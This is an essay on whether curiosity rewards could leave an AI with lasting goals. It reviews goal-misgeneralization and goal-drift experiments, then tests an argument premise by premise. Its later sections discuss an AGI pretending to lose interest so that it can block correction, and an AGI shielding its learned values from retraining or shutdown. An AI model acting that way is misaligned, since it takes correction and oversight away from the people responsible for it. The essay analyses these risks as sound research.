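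Koch and colleagues report that the agent earned much less in the test mazes than in training. But chests were scarcer in the test, so even a perfect agent might have earned less. Koch and colleagues don't report how many surplus keys the agent collected or how often it chased the display.

The agent also lost little reward by making detours for surplus keys. Its discount factor was 0.999, so opening a chest 50 steps later reduced the chest's value by only about 5%. The extra keys are therefore weak evidence of dominance. The agent lost more by chasing the displayed keys, since it gave up whole chests, but it may have mistaken the display for part of the maze.

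### A final want or a habit?

The experiment is good evidence of attachment to keys, at least in the agent's behavior. The agent sought keys in mazes it had never seen, so it wasn't repeating a memorized route, and it sought them even when they no longer led to reward.

The agent's collecting of surplus keys isn't evidence of persistence, because the agent was no longer learning when it found them. It was like the rats that had not tasted the food again since it made them sick. An agent that kept learning in the new mazes might soon have stopped collecting extra keys.

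The experiment also doesn't show that the agent wanted keys for their own sake. Koch and colleagues call key collecting its "behavioral objective," meaning only that this description helps predict what it does. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) sets a higher standard for having a goal, which requires an agent to represent possible outcomes, predict which plans lead to them, and consistently use those predictions to choose plans that lead to the outcomes it favors. The paper cites the key collector as an example of competent behavior directed at the wrong goal, but nobody has shown that it meets all three conditions. A simple rule such as "go to the nearest key" could produce much of the same behavior.

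In another of Koch and colleagues' experiments, an agent played CoinRun, a game in which it jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, beside a wall. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. This agent has two learned parts. The actor chooses actions, and the critic is a value function that helps train the actor but doesn't choose actions. The critic gave high values to scenes at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible.

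Koch and colleagues then let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic gave its highest value to standing just in front of the wall, but the actor kept moving right and went through it all 114 times it got there. The critic had learned to value the wall, but the actor had only learned to move right. The key collector also has an actor and a critic, so its actor might collect surplus keys even if its critic gives them no value. Nobody could tell from its behavior alone whether the critic valued them. Byrnes's proposed AGI would be less likely to have this mismatch between actions and values, because its value function evaluates the plans the AGI is considering.

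### How much experience prevents the mistake?

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues rebuilt the keys-and-chests game. Most of their training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests. The rest had 10 keys and 3 chests, as did the test mazes. With ordinary training, agents collected too many keys unless mazes with surplus keys made up about 10% of the training set. By contrast, Koch and colleagues had found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of CoinRun's training levels prevented most of the failures.

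Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that training can fail to correct the mistake when the situations that reveal it are rare. Suppose 1% of the mazes have surplus keys, and an agent that collects too many earns half of what it could in those mazes. Its average reward is then 0.5% below the best possible. If training stops once the agent is within 1% of the best, the mistake will remain uncorrected.

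Their remedy is to train the agent more on the mazes where it has the most regret, the gap between the reward it earns and the most it could earn. An agent that wastes time on keys has high regret in mazes with few chests, so it gets more training on those mazes. When the researchers calculated the best possible reward exactly, the most flexible version of this method stopped the agent from wasting time on keys even when only 1 training maze in 100,000 had surplus keys. But it did worse than ordinary training when they had to estimate the best reward from the agent's own past scores. High scores are rare in mazes with few chests, so the estimates were too low.

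These agents met surplus keys throughout training. The results therefore concern whether an attachment to useless keys forms, but not how long it would take to fade. The remedy also assumes that the reward function is correct in the revealing mazes. A curiosity reward would violate this assumption, because an AGI would keep getting reward for number theory that didn't help with its assigned task.

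Keys can distract a language model too, even if they have never earned it any reward in the maze. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, found its way across a small maze. When a locked door blocked the path, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the door was removed but the key remained, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. In another maze, one of two equally short paths had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs, compared with 76% in the same maze without the key.

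Arghal and colleagues suspect the model learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. If so, a model can bring to a task both a concept it learned elsewhere and an attachment that came with it. But the model often ignored the key, so the attachment was not dominant. The experiment did not test whether the attachment would fade with training.

### The noisy television

None of those agents had a curiosity reward. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents whose only reward was for curiosity. Each agent predicted what would happen after its next action and got more reward the worse its prediction was. The researchers tried this in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, and used the game scores only to evaluate the agents. With one way of representing the screen, the curious agents outscored an agent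 that acted randomly in 75% of the Atari games.

In Breakout, a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. As the bricks disappear, the pattern becomes more complicated and harder to predict, so the curious agent earned reward by hitting them. Losing all its lives brought back the original wall of bricks, which it had seen many times. The agent therefore tried to stay alive, though nobody had rewarded it for surviving. This is a clear example of attachment through curiosity, since survival became valuable as a means to seeing something new. In a few games, such as Ice Hockey, a curious agent could do worse than a random one because its curiosity reward had little to do with scoring.

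Rewarding an agent for its prediction errors has a well-known flaw, which researchers call the noisy-TV problem. Burda and colleagues also put an agent in a maze with a television it could control. The agent couldn't predict what the television would show next, so it could earn rewards by changing the picture without getting any further through the maze.

Jürgen Schmidhuber had run into the problem in 1991, according to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021). The first solution was to reward an agent for reducing its prediction errors over time. Suppose an agent's error in predicting an unfamiliar room starts at 1 and falls by a fifth with each visit, while its error in predicting random static stays at 1. If the reward equals the prediction error, the agent gets 1 for both at first. By the tenth visit it gets only 0.13 for the room but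 still gets 1 for the static, so the static keeps it interested, just as the endless subject of number theory kept the AGI interested. If the reward equals the drop in error, the agent gets 0.2 for the first visit to the room and less for each later visit. It gets nothing for the static, because it never gets better at predicting it.

Progress is harder to measure in practice because errors vary from moment to moment, so a lucky series of guesses can look like learning. An agent that forgets what it has learned could also earn the same reward again by relearning it. And rewarding progress doesn't stop an agent from endlessly pursuing a subject that always has more to learn, such as number theory.

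Researchers have also tried making the agent ignore anything it can't affect, which works for a television unless the agent has the remote control. Another solution is to reward the agent for going where it has seldom been. That works in small grid worlds but is hard to apply when almost every view is unique.

Results have been mixed. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) tested several curiosity rewards in a maze with a noisy television. Only one beat an agent with no curiosity reward, and only by 0.9 to 0.85. It reduces the reward for surprises that resemble earlier ones. *Prioritized Generative Replay* (2024) gave agents in a similar test 1,800 steps to reach a goal as often as they could, with 10 points each time. Agents without a curiosity bonus averaged 7.3 points and agents with a standard one averaged 5.6, although the margins of error overlap. A bonus for reaching places far from those the agent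 remembered from the same attempt raised the average to 16.3. So a well-chosen curiosity reward can help a great deal even when a noisy television is present.

*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) proposes a reward for cumulative improvement in prediction and tests it on a grid that is half learnable and half random. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, a 2025 conference paper, reports that agents with existing rewards of this kind explore inconsistently and, unlike animals, never settle into a stable pattern. It proposes a reward that compares what a simulated zebrafish is learning with a fixed model of the fish's natural surroundings. Because that model doesn't change, the reward may be less likely to fade as the fish learns. That could make the behavior more lifelike, but a designer who wants curiosity to be temporary would have less reason to expect it to fade by itself.

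The curiosity reward was on in all of these experiments. An agent that watches television instead of looking for the exit shows attachment and some dominance, but none of the experiments tested whether it would keep watching if the reward stopped.

### When curiosity gets in the way

Curiosity can also make an agent worse at its task when there is no television. Programmers usually add the two kinds of reward together:

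total reward = task reward + λ × curiosity reward

The number λ sets how much curiosity counts. Suppose a prize worth 5 lies in one direction and ten unexplored squares lie in the other, each with a curiosity reward of 1. If λ is 1, exploring is worth 10, so the agent ignores the prize. If λ is 0.1, exploring is worth 1, so the agent takes the prize. In the first case, the squares stop being novel once explored, but by then the agent may have learned a route that never passes the prize.

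In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) found that a curiosity reward can help or hurt an agent playing Atari games. It helped a great deal in Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare. In James Bond, an agent rewarded only for the task did much better than a curious one.

No single value of λ suits every game, and the best value can change as an agent learns. Chen and colleagues therefore trained two versions of the agent together, one with both rewards and one with only the task reward. Their method gave the task more weight when the curious version fell behind on it, and let curiosity count for more again when that version kept up. The combined agent did as well as the better of the two ordinary agents in both games, and the researchers report consistent gains across 61 games.

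This gives a programmer a practical way to turn curiosity down without guessing the right moment in advance. The results are also mildly reassuring about whether old interests persist, because the agent could do well at the task once curiosity counted for less. But an agent that scores well could still have some old interests. It could make small detours to places that used to be new, just as the AGI chose a slightly worse way to search for a cancer drug because it involved number theory.

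### Language models that keep following the old goal

Most recent tests of whether a means can become an end use language models that get their goals from written instructions. Intrinsification is one term for this failure, in which an AI system permanently adopts a goal meant only as a means. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) looked for early signs of it in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* by putting models in charge of a simulated investment fund.

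In the main version, the researchers told the model that its overall goal was to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund, but first it had to maximize profits until the fund reached a certain size, as a step toward that goal. It then had to detect that the fund was big enough, start buying low-emission stocks and sell the polluting ones. The profit phase lasted up to 64 rounds of trading, and the researchers observed the model for the next ten.

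The researchers scored what the model bought separately from what it failed to sell. If a model would normally put 80% of its budget into low-emission stocks, but put in only 60% after the profit phase, its drift score for buying was 0.2. The score for failing to sell worked similarly.

In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in what it bought, and at worst it failed to sell a few old stocks. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds. All four models drifted more after longer profit phases, and they were more likely to keep old stocks than to buy the wrong new ones. Keeping the old stocks is similar to how some scientists stayed at Los Alamos because carrying on took less thought than stopping.

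Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the profit phase with long, meaningless text, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. When they replaced the models' earlier replies with random sentences, the models drifted more as the number of these replies grew. This suggests that models tend to continue patterns in their own past behavior. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

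*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also swapped the goals, so that cutting emissions was the temporary step and profit the overall aim. Most of the newer models switched back to profit with little drift, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B had more trouble. When the goal stayed the same and messages only tried to talk the models out of it, none of the newer models drifted noticeably.

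The newer models did much worse when they took over from GPT-4o mini partway through. After a 32-round temporary phase, only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to the main goal within ten rounds. The others typically identified profit correctly as the current goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the low-emission stocks that GPT-4o mini had bought. In a simulated emergency room, where the models had to rank patients, most models returned fully to the main goal.

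This inherited drift is the best evidence about the cause. A model that takes over from another hasn't pursued the temporary goal itself, so it can't have come to value that goal by pursuing it. The experiment also doesn't reward the model or change its learned parameters. The behavior outlasts its purpose because the model is reading a record of past actions, and the drift would presumably disappear if someone deleted that record. An AGI's fascination with primes, however, would be part of what it had learned, so deleting a transcript wouldn't remove it.

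*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a milder everyday version. An agent looking for information about a film finds what it needs, then runs three more searches on the same film before moving on. The paper calls this a subgoal dominating the main task, but the agent wasted only those three searches, so the example is weak evidence of dominance.

Arike and colleagues acknowledge that they studied goals given in instructions, not goals that a model acquires in training. A curiosity reward could create goals of the trained kind. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) argues that such rewards would help language-model agents explore more ways of solving a problem, but that the agents would still lack real interest in the task because they would only be following an incentive. Whether an agent has real interest depends on what happens once the incentive is gone,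 which the drift tests don't examine.

### The missing experiment

The most direct test would be to train an agent with a curiosity reward, switch the reward off, and track what the agent still seeks. None of these studies did this, though some came close. Burda and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents explored an environment using only curiosity, then learned a new task there faster than usual. This shows the exploration was useful. To learn about curiosity goal drift, the researchers would also have to record whether the agents kept returning to things that had once earned a curiosity reward but didn't help with the new task.

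A simple agent would be enough for the experiment, which doesn't require an AGI. The agent could live in a building with an assigned task in one room, a puzzle in another, and in a third a machine that keeps producing new patterns it can learn to predict. At first the agent would get a reward for the task and a curiosity reward for getting better at prediction. A second agent would spend just as long in each room but get only the task reward. If only the first agent came to prefer the pattern room, the curiosity reward would have created an attachment that familiarity alone can't explain.

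The researchers would then set the curiosity reward to zero and compare three groups of agents:

| After the reward stops | What the simple learning rule predicts |
|---|---|
| The agent must keep visiting the pattern room | Its interest fades |
| The agent can go wherever it likes | Its interest falls until something else looks better, then stays there |
| The agent's values can no longer change | Its interest stays as strong as before |

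The first group is the most important. If those agents still preferred the pattern room after hundreds of unrewarded visits, the simple rule would be wrong about them, and their preference would be good evidence of persistence.

The patterns must not help with the task. The researchers should also move the pattern room, because an agent that still walks to the old location has only a habit. They should examine the value function as well as the agent's choices, since the CoinRun agent's actor and critic were inconsistent with each other.

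They could also measure dominance by deducting increasing amounts of task reward for each visit, before and after switching off the curiosity reward. The difference would show how much of the attraction depended on that reward. Finally, they could repeat the experiment with agents that started in different rooms, to see whether the same reward function can produce different lasting interests, as Byrnes thinks it might.

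## From human motives to machine goals: the argument premise by premise

Until someone runs that experiment, the case for expecting curiosity goal drift rests on an argument from people to machines. It has six premises:

1. People often come to want for its own sake something they first wanted only as a means.
2. This happens because the means brings rewards, and the brain learns to value whatever brings rewards.
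3. A brain-like AGI would learn what to value in the same way.
4. A built-in curiosity reward would therefore lead the AGI to value things that its designers care about only as means, or don't care about at all.
5. The AGI would go on valuing those things after its designers tried to correct it.
6. It would pursue them at the expense of what people want.

Byrnes defends premises 3 and 4 and gives reasons to fear that premise 5 is true. But his warning about the digits of π concerns a machine whose curiosity drive is still active.

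### The designer's means and the reward's end

The word "means" is ambiguous in this argument. Inquiry is a means for the AGI's designers, who want a cancer drug and need a machine that can learn, but not for the AGI. At the start of training the AGI has no wish to cure anything, and it gets reward for finding patterns whether or not they are useful. So if it loves finding things out while its curiosity reward is on, it has learned to want what its designers rewarded and has not turned a means into an end.

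Someone who comes to love money, by contrast, wanted food and warmth first, and wanted money in order to get them. To find a parallel in the AGI, we have to look one step further along:

| | A person and money | An AGI and number theory |
|---|---|---|
| What brings reward from the start | Food, warmth, company | Finding new patterns |
| What the learner comes to value through it | Money | Number theory |
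| How to test whether the value lasts | Make money useless | Set the curiosity reward to zero |

The AGI's counterpart to money is therefore number theory. The insurance worker is a closer match to the AGI than the miser is, because her curiosity is probably partly innate too, and number theory satisfied it. She first studied the subject for course credit, which has no counterpart in the AGI.

AI safety researchers distinguish between outer and inner alignment problems. An AGI has an outer problem if its reward function doesn't match what its designers want, and an inner problem if its learned values don't match its reward function. In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes classifies the curiosity drive as an outer problem, though he warns that the distinction can blur when a reward depends on what the agent is thinking. If the programmers set the curiosity reward to zero and the AGI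 still loves primes, its love of primes becomes an inner problem, even though its values haven't changed.

Designers can also reward a means by mistake. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) imagine an AI assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. Alice may like vegetables, or she may hate them and eat them for her health. If she hates them, an assistant that can't tell the difference may keep cooking vegetables when it should be looking for healthier ice cream. Marklund and colleagues proved that one standard way of learning rewards from people's choices can fail completely to separate means from ends. If the method compares single steps, and people choose each step partly for what it will lead to, the learned reward function treats the whole value of a means as if it were an end.

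Designers sometimes do the same thing on purpose, because a program learns faster if it gets rewards for steps toward the goal. A curiosity reward is one such mistake, which the designers hope to undo later.

### Premise 1: people turn means into ends

Misers and the insurance worker seem to support this premise, but people also often drop a means when it no longer serves their end. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) describes someone who wants chocolate and picks up his car keys to drive to the supermarket. When he hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there, he puts the keys down and orders a chocolate pizza. Yudkowsky rarely sees people lose track of plans they made themselves.

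He describes an ideal version of this reasoning, in which an agent calculates the expected utility of each action:

EU(a) = Σ U(o) × P(o | a)

In this formula, a is an action and o is a possible outcome. U(o) is how much the agent wants the outcome for its own sake, and P(o | a) is the probability of the outcome if the agent takes the action. Suppose a woman's sister has pneumonia, and the woman assigns a utility of 1 to her sister's survival and 0 to her death. The sister has a 90% chance of surviving with penicillin and a 30% chance without it, so giving her penicillin has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it has 0.3. If the woman then learns that penicillin would cut her sister's chance of survival to 10%, the expected utility of giving it drops to 0.1 at once. She doesn't need to see penicillin fail first, because she calculates its value from the possible outcomes each time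 instead of storing it.

Real people store values for means because they can't work out every consequence of their actions. Yudkowsky also thinks the brain keeps only loose track of which values are means and which are ends. The belief that we should ban guns feels much like the belief that we should save lives, although many people hold the first only because of the second. They may have to examine their own minds to find out which of their values depend on other values.

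That is a good reason to distrust people's reports about what they want for its own sake, but it's weaker evidence that they keep wanting a means after it stops working. Someone who has never asked herself why she favors a gun ban may still change her mind if she learns that bans increase crime.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, doubts that the distinction between means and ends is sound. He compares it to dividing genes into those that help an organism reproduce and those that the organism exists to pass on. Genes for chlorophyll hardly ever change, but only because so many later genes depend on them, though their stability may make them look like the second kind. Ngo thinks that people similarly start with a few early values and develop strategies for achieving them, which harden and give rise to further strategies. On this view, it makes more sense to ask how easily a goal can be replaced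 and which other goals it can override than to ask whether it is a means or an end.

Those questions are close to persistence and dominance, so the worry about curiosity doesn't depend on a sharp line between means and ends. But hardening can't be what usually happens to a strategy. Many people work for forty years at jobs they never grow to like, and many love an activity the first time they try it, for no particular reason. Premise 1 is true if it means that some people come to love some of their means. Nobody knows how often that happens, and we would need to know that to argue about what an AGI will probably do.

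### Premise 2: reward learning is responsible

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) describes much the same credit assignment as in Byrnes's cake example. When someone out with friends tastes her pizza, credit goes to the thoughts that led her there, such as "it would be fun to see my friends." She wasn't thinking that pizza would activate her reward circuitry, so that thought gets no credit.

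Turner concludes that reward shapes an agent's wants but is not necessarily one of them. If so, an AGI that got curiosity reward while thinking about primes would come to care mainly about primes. It would have little interest in breaking into its own code to give itself reward, because it was never thinking about the reward signal when the reward arrived.

Turner allows that some people care about reward itself. In a footnote, he guesses that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure, unless they were very hungry. Similarly, if the insurance worker would happily take the thrill of discovery without any number theory, number theory is still partly a means for her.

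In 2023 Turner added a note that the essay is about methods in which reward directly adjusts how likely the agent is to take each action and the agent doesn't plan with a model of the world. Byrnes's AGI does plan with one, so the essay doesn't automatically apply to it, though Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion about his own design.

One objection to premise 2 is that people can change what they want by thinking. De Font Reaulx gives the example of someone who wants a donut, reads that it contains 600 calories, and wants it less, without having received any reward or punishment in the meantime. But she presumably wants to be healthy or thin, and has just learned that the donut serves that goal less well than she thought. The planning agent changed its mind in the same way when it learned that the food machine was empty. To show that reasoning can change a final want, de Font Reaulx would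 need a case in which no further goal explains the change.

People also acquire interests in ways that a simple reward rule doesn't explain well. An award can make children less interested in drawing, and obsessive passion seems to depend on self-esteem. The argument can allow for this, because it requires only that reward learning can create new ends, not that nothing else can. But if other processes can also create ends, the human evidence is less useful. Suppose a man devotes his life to mathematics because his father admired mathematicians and he can't imagine being anything else. We can learn little about an AGI from his devotion unless reward learning produced it, and in most human cases nobody has checked whether it did.

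### Premise 3: a brain-like AGI would learn as people do

By definition, a brain-like AGI learns roughly the way people do. But two learners with the same method can end up with very different motives if different things reward them, and an AGI's innate drives might have little in common with ours.

Byrnes (2026) argues in *Two subsystems* that a few drives, such as curiosity, may be necessary for any general intelligence. Most human drives don't seem necessary, including those behind love, guilt, loyalty, disgust and the desire for status. Byrnes points to high-functioning sociopaths, who understand the world well but seem to lack some of the usual social drives. Programmers could also write drives that no animal has had, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance. He expects AGIs, by default, to have curiosity and some of these invented drives but none of the human social ones.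 To add social drives, researchers would have to find out exactly how they work and then persuade companies to include them.

If he is right, the human cases may exaggerate how long an AGI's interests would last, because an AGI would have fewer other rewards to take over from curiosity. For the same reason, they may understate how likely an interest is to dominate while it lasts. When a friend needs help, the insurance worker puts her problems aside because she cares about her friend and would be ashamed to be the kind of person who wouldn't help. An AGI without social drives would lack these reasons to stop, though its designers might manage to give it another.

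### What language models can tell us

Today's language models might seem to be evidence against the argument. They generally follow instructions sensibly and don't abandon their work to study primes. If a user asks Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to make sure a file has no memory leaks, it won't normally delete all the code in the file, although that would technically satisfy the request.

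Byrnes admits that such things sometimes happen, but his main reply is that language models learn differently, getting most of their abilities by imitating human text. He thinks nothing in biology works like this, including the way people imitate one another. A model can reproduce a mathematician's enthusiasm for primes without ever being rewarded for studying them. A brain-like AGI would get its enthusiasm from reward, so he thinks we can't infer from a well-behaved language model that the AGI would behave well. If he is right, we also can't infer much from language models that behave badly, such as those that kept following a temporary goal in the investment-fund tests.

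Byrnes goes further and claims that imitation keeps language models from figuring things out far beyond what people already know, the way human societies have over the centuries. This is the more doubtful part of his case, because models have improved very quickly and developers now follow the imitation stage with a good deal of reinforcement learning. The more reinforcement learning they use, the more premise 3 might apply to language models too. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet tried to analyze what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a model that already has a language model's habits of thought. The answer matters a great deal if AGI is developed from today's systems.

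### Premise 4: a curiosity reward would supply new ends

AI safety researcher Nate Soares (2023) argues in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* that people conflate three things they call curiosity. The first is the behavior of noticing surprises and investigating them until they make sense. The second is the evolved drive that produces this behavior in people. The third is the value people place on curiosity for its own sake. Soares agrees that a capable AI would need the behavior, but denies that it would therefore need the drive or value curiosity as people do.

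He makes the same point about survival. A robot that has to fetch coffee doesn't need a fear of death to work out that it should avoid trucks.

Byrnes thinks much the same about curiosity in an AGI that already knows a lot, so premise 4 depends on how the AGI gets to that point. One commenter on Soares's essay argued that artificial networks may never need a curiosity drive. A kitten has to play because nobody can copy a trained cat's brain into it, but a robot cat could receive a copy of an experienced robot's network and adjust to its new body within minutes. Robots could also pool their experience or learn from the many videos of people doing foolish things. The commenter also suggested that the best explorers might be the opposite of curious, with each robot stubbornly acting on a single theory of the world until it succeeded or was destroyed, and the rest learning from the result.

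Another commenter gave much the same reason as Byrnes for thinking that powerful AIs will probably have curiosity drives unless developers work hard to avoid them.

The second commenter has the better argument about a machine that learns from scratch, because copying can't explain how the first robot cat learned anything. The first commenter is right that there are many other designs. Copying could also make curiosity more dangerous. If a company trained one AGI with a curiosity reward and then made a million copies, every copy would start with the fascinations the original had developed, whereas a woman's fascination with number theory isn't copied into other people.

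### Premise 5: the new ends would survive correction

Under the ordinary learning rule, a value that no longer brings reward fades as long as the agent keeps having the relevant experience. Premise 5 therefore needs a reason to think this wouldn't happen in an AGI. The human cases don't provide one, since most people who keep an old interest still get something from it. The usual reason given is that an intelligent AGI would foresee the correction.

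Programmers today usually fix a misbehaving agent by turning it off, changing its reward function or training environment, and trying again. Byrnes expects this to keep working for a while and then fail, possibly all at once. An AGI that is good at planning would treat the programmers' edits as one more obstacle to plan around, much as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. If it wanted to keep studying primes, it might pretend to have lost interest until it could stop anyone from changing it.

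Turner's reasoning supports this. He describes an AI that has learned to value putting trash away and could press a button that gives it reward. It decides not to, because pressing the button would make it care about the button and put away less trash. Turner's point was that such an AI wouldn't get hooked on reward, which is good news, but an AI that valued primes would protect its interest in them for the same reason. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, adds that the AI in the example would probably want to control the button so that nobody could use it to change its values.

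An AGI intelligent enough to do this might also understand that its interest in primes was a side effect of training, but it would not necessarily give that interest up. Byrnes illustrates this with a thought experiment by the blogger Scott Alexander. Aliens prove that they created us, tell us that we were supposed to eat our children, and offer to fix the faulty gene. We would understand what they had intended, and we would still fight them. In the same way, an AGI could know exactly why its designers had given it a curiosity reward and still want to keep what it had learned to love.

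But people do sometimes try to get rid of their own desires, as when a gambler asks a casino to ban him. Byrnes thinks that when people want to change what they want, pride or shame about how others see them is almost always involved. An AGI without social drives might never feel such pride or shame. If the AGI liked number theory and had no opinion about liking it, Byrnes would expect it to approve of its interest, since the interest leads to more number theory.

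Reflection could also make an unwanted goal broader. Ngo's *Value systematization* describes a process in which an agent comes to see its old values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. For example, an AGI that liked primes, knots and chess problems might decide that it had valued discovering patterns all along. Ngo considers this the most plausible way for an AGI to acquire goals far-reaching enough to give it a reason to take over. Reflection might therefore replace an AGI's fixation on primes with a more ambitious goal. But this is a prediction about machines that don't exist yet, and the same process could also absorb the fixation into a broader goal that people would welcome, such as understanding nature well enough to cure diseases.

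The designers' best hope is an AGI that wants them to be able to correct it, which researchers call a corrigible AGI. Byrnes thinks that early in training, the AGI's motives would be nearly random, so safety would have to depend on its being too incompetent to interfere with its own training. By the time it was competent enough to interfere, it would have to be corrigible. He calls the transition between these two stages "terrifying." Curiosity makes the transition harder, since the AGI would be acquiring interests of its own throughout the first stage.

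Premise 5 is therefore possible but far from certain. It assumes that the AGI can foresee and prevent the correction, and that it cares how much number theory gets done in the future. Human behavior provides little evidence for these assumptions about planning, because people mostly keep their old interests without having to defend them against anyone.

### Premise 6: the new ends would override what people want

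Marklund and colleagues built a mathematical example in which a small reward for a means leads to the worst possible behavior. To adapt it to the AGI, suppose for illustration that a cure is worth 20 to people and each step of study is worth −1. The AGI has to study for one step before it can find a cure, and after each cure it waits about 100 steps for another disease it can work on. If it studies only when it needs to, it produces a net benefit of 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step.

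Suppose the reward function gives the AGI +1 instead of −1 for each step of study. If it finds cures, it earns 21 every 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step. If it keeps studying and never finishes the cure, it earns 1 per step. An AGI that maximizes its average reward will therefore study forever. People get −1 per step, which is the lowest score possible in the example. Any reward for study above about 0.2 per step, a hundredth of the value of a cure, has the same effect.

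Marklund and colleagues think an agent is vulnerable to this when what people really want is very valuable but can't happen often, and the means is always available but does little good by itself. Curiosity seems to fit, since cures are rare but there is always something to study.

The proof covers only their simple example, though, and they leave a more general result for later work. It also assumes that the mistaken reward continues and that the agent maximizes it over the long run. It is therefore good support for Byrnes's warning about leaving curiosity on, but it doesn't establish whether a leftover interest would dominate after the programmers set the reward to zero, when other rewards would be shaping the AGI's behavior and the interest might be fading.

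Liking to do something is also different from wanting as much of it as possible to exist. The insurance worker likes to spend Sunday evenings on number theory, but she doesn't seem to want the world to contain as many theorems as possible. If she did, she might spend her Sundays raising money for mathematics departments. Byrnes argues that dangerous plans, such as seizing resources or preventing shutdown, come mainly from preferences about the future, especially the distant future, because such plans take time to produce results. An AGI that only liked working on primes would have less reason to cover the Earth with computers than one that wanted as many digits of π as possible.

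Curiosity could produce either kind of preference. If credit goes to whatever the AGI is thinking about when the reward arrives, it would often go to the activity, which might make the milder kind more common. But an AGI that plans years ahead could easily come to value the results too. Byrnes doesn't think designers can solve the problem by leaving out preferences about the future, because an AGI without them wouldn't get much done, and a less careful company would build one that had them. He notes that people have both kinds and still developed science and a global economy. He thinks a brain-like AGI could have a similar mixture, though nobody knows exactly how to give it one.

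An AGI's interest can do harm without leading it to take over the world. For example, the slight preference for number theory led to a worse search for a cancer drug. Premise 6 is much more plausible for such small sacrifices than for catastrophe. The human evidence suggests the same, since most people who love a subject give up some sleep or money for it and very few give up everything.

### Would a curious machine protect people?

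Elon Musk has argued that curiosity would make an AI safer. When he launched his company xAI in July 2023, he proposed to build an AI that was "maximally curious" and would try to understand the universe. He thought such an AI would be on humanity's side because a world with people is far more interesting than one without them, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming morality into the machine, which raises the question of whose morality to use. He also worried that an AI trained to be good might flip to the opposite.

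Musk wants curiosity to be the AGI's permanent goal, whereas Byrnes wants to turn it off as soon as the AGI can manage without it. Musk's idea has some merit. If curiosity attaches an AGI to subjects that never stop surprising it, humans are a good candidate, because we are hard to predict and keep inventing new things to learn about.

Scott Alexander replied in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and the flies usually fare badly. An AI that found people interesting might find their suffering as interesting as their happiness. It might make half of humanity miserable as a control group. It might also lose interest. Scientists have occasionally built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, then gone back to less pleasant experiments once they knew. And if the AI could scan everyone and run simulations using few resources,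 it might not need living people at all.

Alexander also doubts that anyone knows how to give an AI the curiosity Musk has in mind. Suppose xAI rewarded its AI whenever it seemed curious, and the AI searched for lost Mayan cities and explored the moons of Neptune. It might have learned to want complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system. The easiest way to achieve that could be to empty the solar system, leaving nothing to be uncertain about. Or it might value complexity but define it so that random noise is more complex than people, as when a curious agent stops to watch static on a television.

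Alexander sees little evidence for Musk's worry that a moral AI might flip. He points out that if this did happen, a maximally curious AI could also flip and come to prefer boring moon rocks to interesting people.

Alexander's first objection is that being interested in something is different from caring what happens to it. A biologist may be fascinated by a parasite she hopes to exterminate. This is the more serious of his objections because it would apply even if engineers could install exactly the curiosity they wanted. Musk is probably right that a curious AI would find people worth studying, but his argument requires it to want them to be free and happy, and curiosity gives it no reason to. Soares adds that keeping people around isn't the most efficient way to satisfy curiosity.

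Alexander doesn't object to an AI that wants to understand the universe, as long as that isn't the whole plan for keeping it safe. He would rather start with an AI that follows orders. Its owner could then order it to be curious and tell it to stop if it began dissecting people.
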